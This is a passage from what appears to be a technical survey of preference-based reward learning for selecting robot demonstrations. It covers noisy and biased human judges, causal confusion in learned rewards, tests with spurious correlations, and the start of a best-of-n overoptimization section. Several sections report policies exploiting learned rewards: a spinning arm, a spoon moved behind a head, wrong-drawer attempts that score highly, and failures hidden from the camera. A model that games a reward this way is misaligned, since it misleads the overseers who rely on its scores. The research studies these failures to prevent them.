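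Six votes should have removed most random errors. If each rater is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right on 91% of the pairs without a tied vote. The Beam Rider majority was right only 63% of the time, which is what independent raters would produce if each were right about 55% of the time. Either the workers were close to guessing or many of them made the same mistakes. Brown and colleagues suspected that some workers clicked at random, and regarded the figures as a worst case.

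### Swapping neighbours in a correct ranking

In a controlled test, Brown and colleagues sorted nine poor Hopper demonstrations by true return, then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list to put increasing numbers of pairs in the wrong order. They trained nine policies at each noise level. Performance began to decline gradually only after about 15% of the pairs were wrong.

Nine recordings form 36 pairs, so 15% is five or six pairs. Swapping neighbours in the ranking also mostly misorders recordings of similar quality, where a mistake does the least harm, whereas a human judge might rank a failure above a clean success. Almost any Hopper segment shows how well the body is running, so the many correctly labelled comparisons can offset a wrong one.

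The tolerable rate of wrongly ranked pairs varies by task. In the rater study, learning still succeeded on Beam Rider with 37% of pairs ranked wrongly but failed on Pong with 20%. With PAIL's scripted judges, performance began to fall at an error rate of about 10%.

### What random errors do to a ranking

Suppose a judge would prefer $\tau_1$ with probability $P$, but a slip reverses each answer with probability $e$. The recorded answer favours $\tau_1$ if the judge preferred it and did not slip, or preferred $\tau_2$ and did:

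$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(P - \tfrac12\big)$$

If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so $P'$ stays on the same side of one half as $P$. Random flips shrink the difference between two recordings without reversing their order. With $e = 0.2$, a probability of 0.88 falls to 0.73, and the score gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers from it falls from 2 to about 1. Christiano and colleagues assume that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the same formula with $e = 0.05$.

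Flips also don't change the expected order of the whole ranking if judges compare every pair equally often and the model fits a separate score to each recording. Under these ideal conditions, the Bradley–Terry model ranks recordings by how many comparisons they win, and flips pull every recording's expected share of wins towards one half by the same factor.

That argument holds only with unlimited answers. If two good recordings have $P = 0.55$, a 95% chance that most answers favour the better one requires about 270 comparisons of that pair without slips, and about 750 with $e = 0.2$. The number grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Nobody collects hundreds of answers for one pair, so the ranking of similar recordings depends on what the network learned from other pairs.

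People also make more errors when they compare recordings of similar quality, so overall accuracy can mislead in the same way as a correlation over the whole pool. If a good and a bad operator each supply half the recordings, a judge who always prefers the good operator's recording to the bad operator's, but guesses when both come from the same operator, is right on about 75% of pairs. The judge's answers still can't be used to tell which of the good operator's recordings are best.

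Errors that judges share are worse, because voting amplifies them. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right about a pair, a majority vote of six is right 25% of the time, excluding ties. If all the judges like smooth motion, for example, they would all tend to favor the same smooth but wasteful recordings. A filter would then keep those recordings, because it selects the highest scores even when they are wrong.

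### Summed reward or regret

Judges may also consistently use a different standard from the one assumed in fitting the model. The usual assumption is that they compare segments by total reward. Knox and colleagues compared this assumption with one based on regret in a study of people who knew the reward.

The subjects first learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

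| Model of the judge | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well, even with the true reward. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's position more.

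With roughly 20 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted with the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, rewards fitted with either model always did. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

If judges answer by regret but a program is trained as if they answered by summed reward, the program learns something close to the optimal advantage of each step, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is how much an action loses compared with the best one available. These losses add up to the regret of the whole recording, so the score can still rank recordings sensibly. The regret model assumes that judges recognise good behaviour when they see it, which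 is less likely for people who have never done the task.

Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed some subjects each segment's summed reward or regret without telling them to use it. Their answers became more consistent with the quantity shown. This can't work in practice, because calculating either quantity requires the true reward.

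Training people to calculate either regret or summed reward also shifted their answers, but only the regret training led to better learned rewards. When subjects switched to a different game, only the summed-reward training carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to apply in an unfamiliar setting. Rewording the question without training people helped in only some settings. A robotics team could still tell judges whether to favor the outcome, the decisions or the speed, since this takes little effort.

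### What people miss when they watch robots

People who compare robot videos often agree with each other. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two people independently compared 200 pairs and agreed on 88%. If their errors were independent, each would be right about 94% of the time. Their accuracy could be lower, though, because two people who overlook the same event can agree on the wrong answer.

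Navasardyan and colleagues found oversights of this kind when they compared the judges' choices with a score based on separate notes about each video. A completed task starts at 5 points and loses half a point for one or two retries, half a point for minor harm such as a light collision, and 2 points for severe harm. The score matched the judges' choices on 80% of pairs, and some of the mismatches occurred because judges had missed a brief retry or a harmful event.

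Details such as retries and collisions can matter for cloning. In simulation, the researchers trained policies on equal amounts of data chosen in different ways from 1,926 attempts at putting an object in a basket. With the smallest training set, the policy trained on the highest-scoring attempts succeeded 95.9% of the time and caused harm in 31.9% of trials. The policy trained on randomly chosen successes succeeded 91.4% of the time and caused harm in 40.1% of trials. With four times as much data, the two policies performed almost equally. The simulator detected the retries and collisions, so this test shows how much a judge who missed none of them could help.

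Judges can disagree with a score without being mistaken. In *RoboArena* (2025), which compares policies on physical robots, evaluators chose a winner and also gave each attempt a rough score for partial success. In 11% of evaluations, the choice did not match the evaluator's own scores. Some evaluators had scored both attempts equally but preferred the robot that moved more decisively.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar conflict between people's choices and the true return. Its five volunteers could see each segment's return above the animation, but in some pairs most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. An accuracy test counts those choices as errors, but for someone choosing demonstrations to copy, clumsiness may be a real fault that the reward leaves out.

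### When the camera hides the outcome

A careful judge can be wrong because the video doesn't show what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges who see only an observation $o$ of each trajectory and compare the returns they expect from it:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbb{E}[R \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid o_2])}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R \mid o]$ is the average return under the judge's beliefs about what the observation means, and the formula leaves out a constant for how consistently the judge answers.

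Suppose a nut on the rod is worth 10 points and a nut on the table is worth 0. In recording A, the nut falls, but the arm blocks the camera's view. The judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the nut is on the rod, so A seems to be worth 8. In recording B, the operator fumbles in full view before placing the nut, so the true return is 6. The judge prefers A with probability 0.88.

More comparisons would only reinforce mistakes that judges make because they can't see everything that happens in a trajectory. Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, the standard method with unlimited comparisons learns the return that judges expect, up to a constant, rather than the true return. If several failures in a pool are hidden behind the robot's arm, a filter could rank all of them above real but untidy successes.

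A single view can hide a lot. In *RMTL* (2026), a vision-language model gives substantially different scores to six camera views of the same instant in a robot task. The method averages the six scores. Averaging smooths out odd readings, but if five cameras are blocked and the sixth shows the nut on the table, the sixth should decide. People given all the views could make that judgment. Lang and colleagues also consider modelling the judge's beliefs explicitly, which sometimes recovers the true return and sometimes leaves it ambiguous however many answers the judge gives.

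### COMPILER: judges who can separate only clear cases

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* that judges can't rank similar recordings at all. Their method, COMPILER, treats the pool as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of recordings comes from an expert and the rest from non-experts.

A judge draws two recordings. If one is expert and the other is not, the judge puts the expert one in a set $\Gamma^+$ and the other in $\Gamma^-$. If both are of the same kind, the judge can't tell them apart and assigns them at random. Both recordings are expert with probability $\alpha^2$, and exactly one is with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The expert share of each set is therefore

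$$\Gamma^+:\; \alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 \qquad\qquad \Gamma^-:\; \alpha^2$$

When experts make up 10% of the pool, they make up 19% of $\Gamma^+$ and 1% of $\Gamma^-$. When they make up half the pool, they make up 75% of $\Gamma^+$ and 25% of $\Gamma^-$. Cloning $\Gamma^+$ would therefore copy a lot of poor behaviour.

The difference between the sets still reveals what the expert does. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ describe how often each state–action pair occurs in the two sets, and $p_E$ how often it occurs in expert behaviour. Solving the two mixture equations gives

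$$p_E = \frac{1+\alpha}{2\alpha}\, p_+ - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\, p_-$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 5.5 times $p_+$ minus 4.5 times $p_-$. Subtracting one large, noisy quantity from another makes training unstable, so COMPILER rearranges the equation. It uses adversarial imitation, as CAIL and PAIL do, to train the policy until a mixture of the policy's behaviour and $\Gamma^-$ looks like $\Gamma^+$.

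If $\alpha$ is unknown, a version called COMPILER-E estimates it. The set $\Gamma^+$ is equivalent to a mixture of $\Gamma^-$ and pure expert data, in which $\Gamma^-$ has the share

$$\beta = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

The method searches for the largest share of $\Gamma^-$ that could be contained in $\Gamma^+$. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, estimates $\beta$ from the classifier's outputs, discards the recorded steps that seem to be in the wrong set, and repeats. This identifies $\alpha$ only if neither kind of behaviour is a mixture that includes the other, a condition that fails if an expert sometimes acts exactly like a novice.

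Cai and colleagues tested pools of 100 recordings on four MuJoCo bodies, with expert recordings making up 10% to 50% of each pool. The table gives average returns for the 10% pools, the hardest case.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation, expert data only | 1,195 | 3,205 | 100 | 3,470 |
| COMPILER, share known | 923 | 2,968 | 99 | 3,343 |
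| COMPILER-E, share estimated | 893 | 3,305 | 90 | 3,365 |
| Adversarial imitation on $\Gamma^+$ | 862 | 2,890 | 75 | 2,884 |
| CAIL | 729 | 1,663 | 50 | 2,024 |
| T-REX | −308 | 2,778 | 7 | 1,007 |

COMPILER came close to imitation of pure expert data on three of the four bodies. It did only slightly better than imitation of $\Gamma^+$ on HalfCheetah and Hopper. With 50% experts, CAIL did slightly better than COMPILER on Hopper and Swimmer, helped by labels for 5% of the recordings. COMPILER kept at least 96% of its performance when Cai and colleagues gave it a value of $\alpha$ that was wrong by up to 5%, though an error that small is an easy test.

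T-REX had a poor starting point because the researchers trained it to rank every trajectory in $\Gamma^+$ above every one in $\Gamma^-$. With 10% experts, about 80% of those pairs contain either two expert trajectories or two non-expert ones. Behaviour cloning on $\Gamma^+$ had a return of 3 on Hopper, where the weaker non-expert averaged 1,142. Because the cloned policy did so much worse than every demonstrator it copied, this result is weak evidence of how cloning would work on data selected this way.

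The researchers used no human judges. They filled the two sets with trajectories from agents of widely different skill, in exactly the proportions that error-free judges would produce. A real pool also includes skill levels in between, so judges would find some expert–novice pairs hard to compare.

### Remedies for noisy answers

COMPILER's difficulty comes partly from not letting the judge answer "can't tell". If the judge could give that answer and the researchers set those pairs aside, $\Gamma^+$ would contain only expert recordings. When 10% of the recordings are from experts, only 18% of random pairs would be clear, so judges would have to watch more pairs, but this approach requires no estimate of $\alpha$ and no training in a simulator. The judges would, however, need to know when they can't tell.

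Annotators should be able to answer "can't tell" separately from "equally good". A tie is evidence that two scores are close, but someone who can't tell because the camera was blocked gives no evidence about the scores. Forcing a choice can still work, because random answers to close pairs cancel out on average. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared segments of two simulated robot tasks with no tie option. On one task, the method learned significantly better policies from their answers than every method it was compared with. Forced choices become harmful when people share a habit for deciding close pairs, such as choosing the faster arm.

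Labeling each pair several times helps correct for slips and inattention. But the six answers spent on one pair could instead label six different pairs, so it may be better to repeat only a small sample and use it to measure the noise. Majority voting also gives careless and careful judges equal weight. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) tests an alternative that estimates which judges are reliable. Without known answers, the estimate has to rely on how much judges agree, so judges who share a bias can look reliable.

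Getting judges to pay closer attention may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) reports that people judged more accurately when they had to write a reason for each choice, but gives no figure for the improvement. Asking separately about drops, retries and collisions would address the oversights reported in *RoboGrade* more directly.

A robust loss limits how much one wrong answer can affect the reward. The simplest version replaces $P$ with $P' = (1-2e)P + e$ in the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the network scores $\tau_1$ five points above $\tau_2$ and a judge picks $\tau_2$. The ordinary gradient has magnitude 0.99, but with $e = 0.05$ it is only 0.11. Because the loss treats an answer that strongly contradicts the network as a probable mistake, it may also discount a correct answer from the one judge who noticed a collision.

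Researchers often test robust methods by flipping preference labels at random. In *TREND* (2025), a scripted judge reverses 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers, regardless of how close the pair is. By the formula above, such flips leave the correct order intact, so passing this test doesn't show that a method can handle errors shared by all judges.

Pairs on which several reward networks disagree should be the most informative to ask about, and in simulations by Shin and colleagues they usually were. But people often find these pairs hard to compare. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *CLARIFY* that people answered more often and more accurately as the difference in true return grew. Their method learns a map that places two segments far apart if judges could compare them and close together if judges skipped the pair. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers are common, and among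 those picks the ones on which the reward networks disagree most.

On a simulated walker, people judged 87% of pairs correctly when CLARIFY chose the pairs, compared with 67% when they were chosen by disagreement alone. The final policy's average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement alone. Accuracy was higher partly because the questions were easier, but the better policy suggests that the answers were also more useful. With a scripted judge, choosing only the very clearest pairs lowered the success rate from 77.5% to 61.3% on one task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on another, probably because the pairs were too alike.

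Disagreement between networks can also reflect disagreement between people. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), one method did much worse on two tasks when it chose its own pairs from crowd-sourced answers than when it took them at random. The researchers suspect that the labellers wanted different things.

Easy pairs are enough to filter out the bad recordings, and removing those accounted for most of the gain in the Square experiment with L2D. However, they do little to sort the good recordings. A sensible plan is to start with random pairs and clearly different pairs, then use the remaining comparisons for recordings near the cut-off, with full-length video, several camera angles and a "can't tell" option. If careful judges still disagree about the recordings near the cut-off, loosening it to keep them all is safer than ranking them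 by guesswork.

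## Controlled tests of misleading features

A learned reward can rely on the wrong feature even if every judge answers correctly. Suppose the skilled operators in a pool happened to record in the afternoon and the unskilled ones in the evening. The judges look only at how well the nut goes onto the rod, but image brightness also predicts their answers.

The quality of the placement determines the true return, and the true return, plus some random error, determines the judge's answer. Brightness affects neither the return nor the answer. It correlates with quality only because the recording schedule determined both who was working and how much light there was. But the network receives brightness as an input, and the loss falls whenever an input helps predict the answer, even if it doesn't influence the answer. The network can therefore learn to reward brightness, an error researchers call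 causal confusion.

### Three tasks with error-free answers

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. As in D-REX, the researchers added random actions to a policy to get recordings of widely varying quality, but they used a policy trained on the true reward. A scripted judge compared every pair of the 324 recordings, giving 52,326 comparisons. Another 60 recordings from the same source gave 1,770 comparisons for testing.

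They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
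| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

This is a clear case of reward misidentification. The last two rows show that the successful policy earned less of the learned reward than the unsuccessful one on all three tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore worked, since the successful policy would have earned more if the only problem had been a failure to find good behaviour.

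On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast-moving states had slightly higher true rewards in the training recordings, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. No recording showed the arm spinning very fast, but the policy could spin it that fast, and at very high speeds the reward for speed outweighed any reward related to the target. The same learned reward correctly ranked a recording in which the arm reached the target above one in which it only folded up.

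On Feeding, the network learned the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth instead of the absolute distance. For example, the spoon's position might be −10 cm in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and +10 cm behind the head. The true reward for distance is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. A reward that rises with position matches it everywhere in front of the face, where nearly all the recordings took place. Optimising that reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

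More comparisons helped only on Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with all 52,326. On the other two tasks, the rate never exceeded 0.10. Tien and colleagues also tried comparing recordings of the policy's own behaviour and refitting the reward, but the misidentification persisted after 50 rounds. A similar remedy had stopped the endless volleys in Pong.

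HalfCheetah was an exception, where the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. The learned reward seems more likely to be wrong when quality depends on several things, as it does on Square.

### Distractors, noise and hidden food

The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time. Reacher's true reward uses only the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing them improved the policy greatly, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added them back. Removing distractors did not help on Feeding, because the learned reward there misused the spoon's position, a relevant input, and deleting inputs can't fix that kind of error.

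Tien and colleagues also gave the scripted judge four kinds of fault:

- It answered with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made mistakes mainly on close pairs (under 3% of all answers).
- It was short-sighted, and discounted earlier rewards by 1% per step.
- It skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor.
- It reversed 10% of its answers at random.

Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. With the first and third faults, accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least as high as with a perfect judge. One learned reward with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

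For selection, the direct measurements of the Feeding rewards are more useful than the policies. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions and is 0 when they are equivalent. On the kind of recordings used for training, the reward learned from the noisy judge was 0.136 from the true reward, and the one from the perfect judge was 0.165. On behaviour from reinforcement learning, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for the noisy judge and 0.130 for the perfect one. The noise made the reward less accurate on behaviour outside the recordings, which a filter does not score.

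Hiding information from the reward network had a different effect in one Feeding test, where the network could observe the spoon and the person but not the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The 97% is far above the 60% in the table for nominally the same task, so these rates are safe to compare only within this test. On the training recordings, the learned reward was already at a distance of 0.684 from the true one, compared with 0.165 with full information. A filter based on it could easily keep recordings in which the food is spilled.

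### Planted correlations in a grid world

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, that deliberately includes misleading correlations, unlike the Feeding task, where the correlation arose by accident. The benchmark has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training, but this changes in the test. For example, most of the keys that the agent has to fetch during training are yellow.

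At most 10% of the recordings had low returns, which resembles a pool from mostly competent operators. This makes the problem harder because few recordings show calm water with the agent in the wrong place.

The researchers' remedy, IMPEC, builds a complete ordering of some of the recordings. To add a new one, the judge compares it with a recording already in the ordering, then with one in the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear. Placing a recording among 30 others takes about five comparisons. Because the ordering is complete, those comparisons also imply how the new recording compares with all the rest. The learned reward shortens the search by providing a starting point, and recordings of equal quality share a place.

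IMPEC picks the next recording by information gain:

$$I = H(\theta \mid T, \xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi, T, \xi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward network's weights, $T$ is the current ordering, $\xi$ is the candidate recording and $\psi$ is its place in the ordering. $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, so $I$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from learning that place. The network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and the program draws ten sets from it. If five sets put the candidate firmly at the top and five firmly at the bottom, learning its true place rules out half of the sets, and the gain is $\log 2$. If all ten put it in the same place, the gain is zero. This is a weakness because ten versions of the network that all rely on calm water will also agree, even when they are wrong.

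With the same number of answers, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks. On Lava, where the agent has to cross a gap in a row of lava, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. But each method had only five runs, and only one of the six differences had a p-value below 0.05. In a larger test with 25 runs each, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with the standard method ($p = 0.08$). Choosing pairs by information gain without building an ordering also failed in 6 runs, so the ordering probably matters more than how the pairs are chosen. The standard method became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 answers, five times as many as IMPEC used.

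Chen and colleagues kept the judge's error rate low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place in the ranking, and every comparison inferred from that place may then be wrong.

### Good pair accuracy with a bad top

Both studies measured failure after reinforcement learning. Neither cloned the top-ranked recordings, and the rewards in the study by Tien and colleagues ranked unseen recordings from the same source well. A filter using the Reacher reward would probably have picked recordings of an arm reaching its target, because the data contained no recordings of a spinning arm. So these results are much stronger evidence against optimising a learned reward than against filtering with one.

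However, a reward that ranks 93% to 98% of pairs correctly can still select bad recordings. Suppose a misleading feature puts ten terrible recordings at the top of a pool of 300, and every other pair is in the right order. Each of the ten is wrongly ranked above 290 better recordings. That makes 2,900 wrong pairs out of 44,850, so the ranking is still 93.5% accurate. But if the filter keeps the top 30 recordings, a third of them are terrible, and if it keeps the top ten, all of them are.

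Something close to this happened with Robometer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some attempts opened the upper drawer instead. The researchers scored 512 attempts by a policy that had never trained on a learned reward, and measured how often a random success outscored a random failure. The answer was 85.0% for all failures but only 53.9% for wrong-drawer failures, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure:

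$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Only 72 of the 424 failures opened the wrong drawer, so $\lambda = 0.17$. The other failures mostly achieved nothing, and successes outscored them 91.4% of the time. These easy comparisons outnumbered the harder ones with wrong-drawer failures by about five to one, so the overall average mostly reflected the easy comparisons.

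In a larger set of 20,992 attempts on a second layout, the overall figure was still 81.3%. But 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer, as did 156 of the top 256. A random 16 would have included about three such attempts. Many of the attempts came from policies trained to score well with Robometer, so a pool of human recordings should contain fewer wrong attempts that score highly. However, the original policy, before this training, showed the same reversal.

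That starting policy also provides a rare test of selection itself, because at one stage the researchers had trained it on recorded attempts weighted by Robometer's score, much as the exponential rule would weight them. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 trials. With so few failures, chance could just about explain the increase, and there was no unweighted control, but the result is what one would expect if weighting by a biased score spreads the bias to the policy.

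### New people, places and cameras

A new pool of demonstrations may not share the accidental correlations of the old one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true and spurious parts, and notes that problems arise when the relationship between them changes.

Say a score is the sum of the true return $Y$ and an irrelevant feature $Z$, such as brightness. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is $c$. The correlation between score and true return is then

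$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

and the share of pairs in the right order is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation $c$ of brightness with quality | Pairs in the right order | Average true return of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in the original pool | 90% | 1.66 |
| 0 | 75% | 1.24 |
| −0.8 | 60% | 0.55 |

Half of this score is useless, yet it orders 90% of pairs correctly in the original pool. If the good operators in the next pool work in the evening, filtering loses most of its benefit. A score based only on brightness would do far worse, putting most pairs in the wrong order.

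Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested colour as a misleading feature. A simulated robot had to move the larger of two cubes, and within each task that cube was always the same colour during training. The researchers then swapped the colours and tested whether the learned reward still ranked pairs of recordings correctly. Because no policy was optimised against the reward, the test applies directly to selecting demonstrations.

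| Task and input | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, object data | 98% | 54% |
| Place in bin, object data | 100% | 83% |
| Pick up, images | 83% | 17% |
| Pull, images | 100% | 5% |

A filter using the last of these rewards would choose the wrong cube almost every time. Background colour had a similar effect. When good recordings had a blue floor and bad ones a grey floor, swapping the floors reduced accuracy on a pushing task to 23%. These correlations were perfect by design, but a real pool will usually contain some exceptions.

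More varied data helped more than collecting more of the same comparisons. For a reward trained on two tasks together, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours only from 57% to 69%. Training one reward on four tasks, two with a large red cube and two with a large blue one, raised accuracy on the pulling task with image inputs from 5% to 59%.

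The paper's method, ReCouPLe, also uses the judge's reason for an answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents recordings. The method splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the answer while keeping the remainder's contribution equal for both recordings. Accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose to 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason. A program wrote the reasons, and people may give vaguer ones.

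The accuracy of general-purpose reward models also varies by setting. The model introduced in *RoboReward* (2026), which rates robot videos from 1 to 5, had an average error of 0.67 points overall but 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed robot. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes models of this type as prone to misjudging scenes that have the same meaning but look different. These differences are another reason to test a model on one's own pool of demonstrations. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a similar warning about language models.

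### Checking a score before using it

**Accuracy near the top.** The first check is to have people compare pairs drawn only from the highest-scoring recordings. In the example with ten terrible recordings, the ranking is 93.5% accurate overall, but among the top 30 it orders only 235 of 435 pairs correctly (54%). Even an unbiased score is less accurate near the top, so the size of the errors matters as well as their number. Swapping two good recordings is harmless, but ranking a failure above a clean success is a warning sign.

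Research on language models supports this emphasis. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that errors among the highest-rated outputs do the most damage under optimisation. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how often a reward model ranks the best of several answers first, which a single scoring error can prevent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by the harm they do in training. Its measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. The equivalent for a filter would be to count only the errors that move a recording across the cut-off.

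**Matched and reversed pairs.** To test whether a score relies on recording length, one can compare recordings of equal length. Accuracy close to 50% would mean that the score was using little besides length. But matched pairs can miss partial reliance. A score based half on quality and half on brightness would rank recordings of equal brightness perfectly, because they would differ only in quality. To detect partial reliance, the pairs should put the feature and quality in conflict, such as a good recording in dim light against a poor one in bright light. Hwang and colleagues ran this kind of test by swapping colours. In a separate experiment, they found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy outside its training conditions and the success of policies trained on it, though they compared only four kinds of reward.

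In simulation, a program can change the feature and leave everything else unchanged. Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, rendered the images again and rescored them. The average score for attempts that opened the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successful attempts fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. With real video, it is easier to change the instruction. When the researchers changed it to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

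**Average scores by type of failure.** Under exponential weights, a type of recording $c$ that makes up a share $p(c)$ of the pool makes up this share of the weighted training set:

$$p_\beta(c) = p(c)\,\frac{\text{average of } e^{\hat S/\beta} \text{ within } c}{\text{average of } e^{\hat S/\beta} \text{ in the pool}}$$

With gentle weights (a large $\beta$), a type of failure gains weight if its average score is above the pool's, even if successes score higher still. In the drawer test, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so weighting would have increased the share of both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict whether reinforcement learning would increase wrong-object failures, and they were right in all nine of their studies. They made seven of these predictions before training. Comparing the averages requires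 people to label a few hundred attempts at most, watching each video once.

Blind review is a simple precaution in which people judge a mix of selected and rejected recordings without seeing the scores. If ten of the 30 selected recordings are terrible, a reviewer who watches ten of those 30 at random has a 0.6% chance of missing all the terrible ones. The reviewers should not be the original judges, who might repeat a shared mistake.

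Watching recordings one by one can't reveal every problem. Agia and colleagues had a physical robot take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Each demonstration was sound, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. In tests against white, the cloned policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. A filter that learned to tell failed attempts from successful ones seemed to associate failure with the stacked book instead of the background. Their method, CUPID, removed many of the horizontal pulls against white and raised the success rate to 84%. Counting how often each movement occurs with each background, before and after filtering, would reveal the same imbalance without any robot trials, but only if someone thought to check the background.

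## When the ranking is exploited

A biased score does limited damage when it ranks a fixed pool of recordings that people made before the score existed, because only some of its errors fall near the top of the ranking. This protection weakens when the pool grows but the number of recordings kept does not, when a model's own high-scoring output is added to the pool, or when people supply comparisons or demonstrations to influence the result.

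### Best-of-n selection

The cleanest measurements of the effects of stricter selection come from language models. Best-of-$n$ selection samples $n$ answers to the same question from a language model, scores each with a learned reward and returns the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, so increasing $n$ changes only how strict the selection is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward, using it in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons without error, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then sampled $n$ answers to each prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and measured its gold score. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

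They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gain in gold score closely follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

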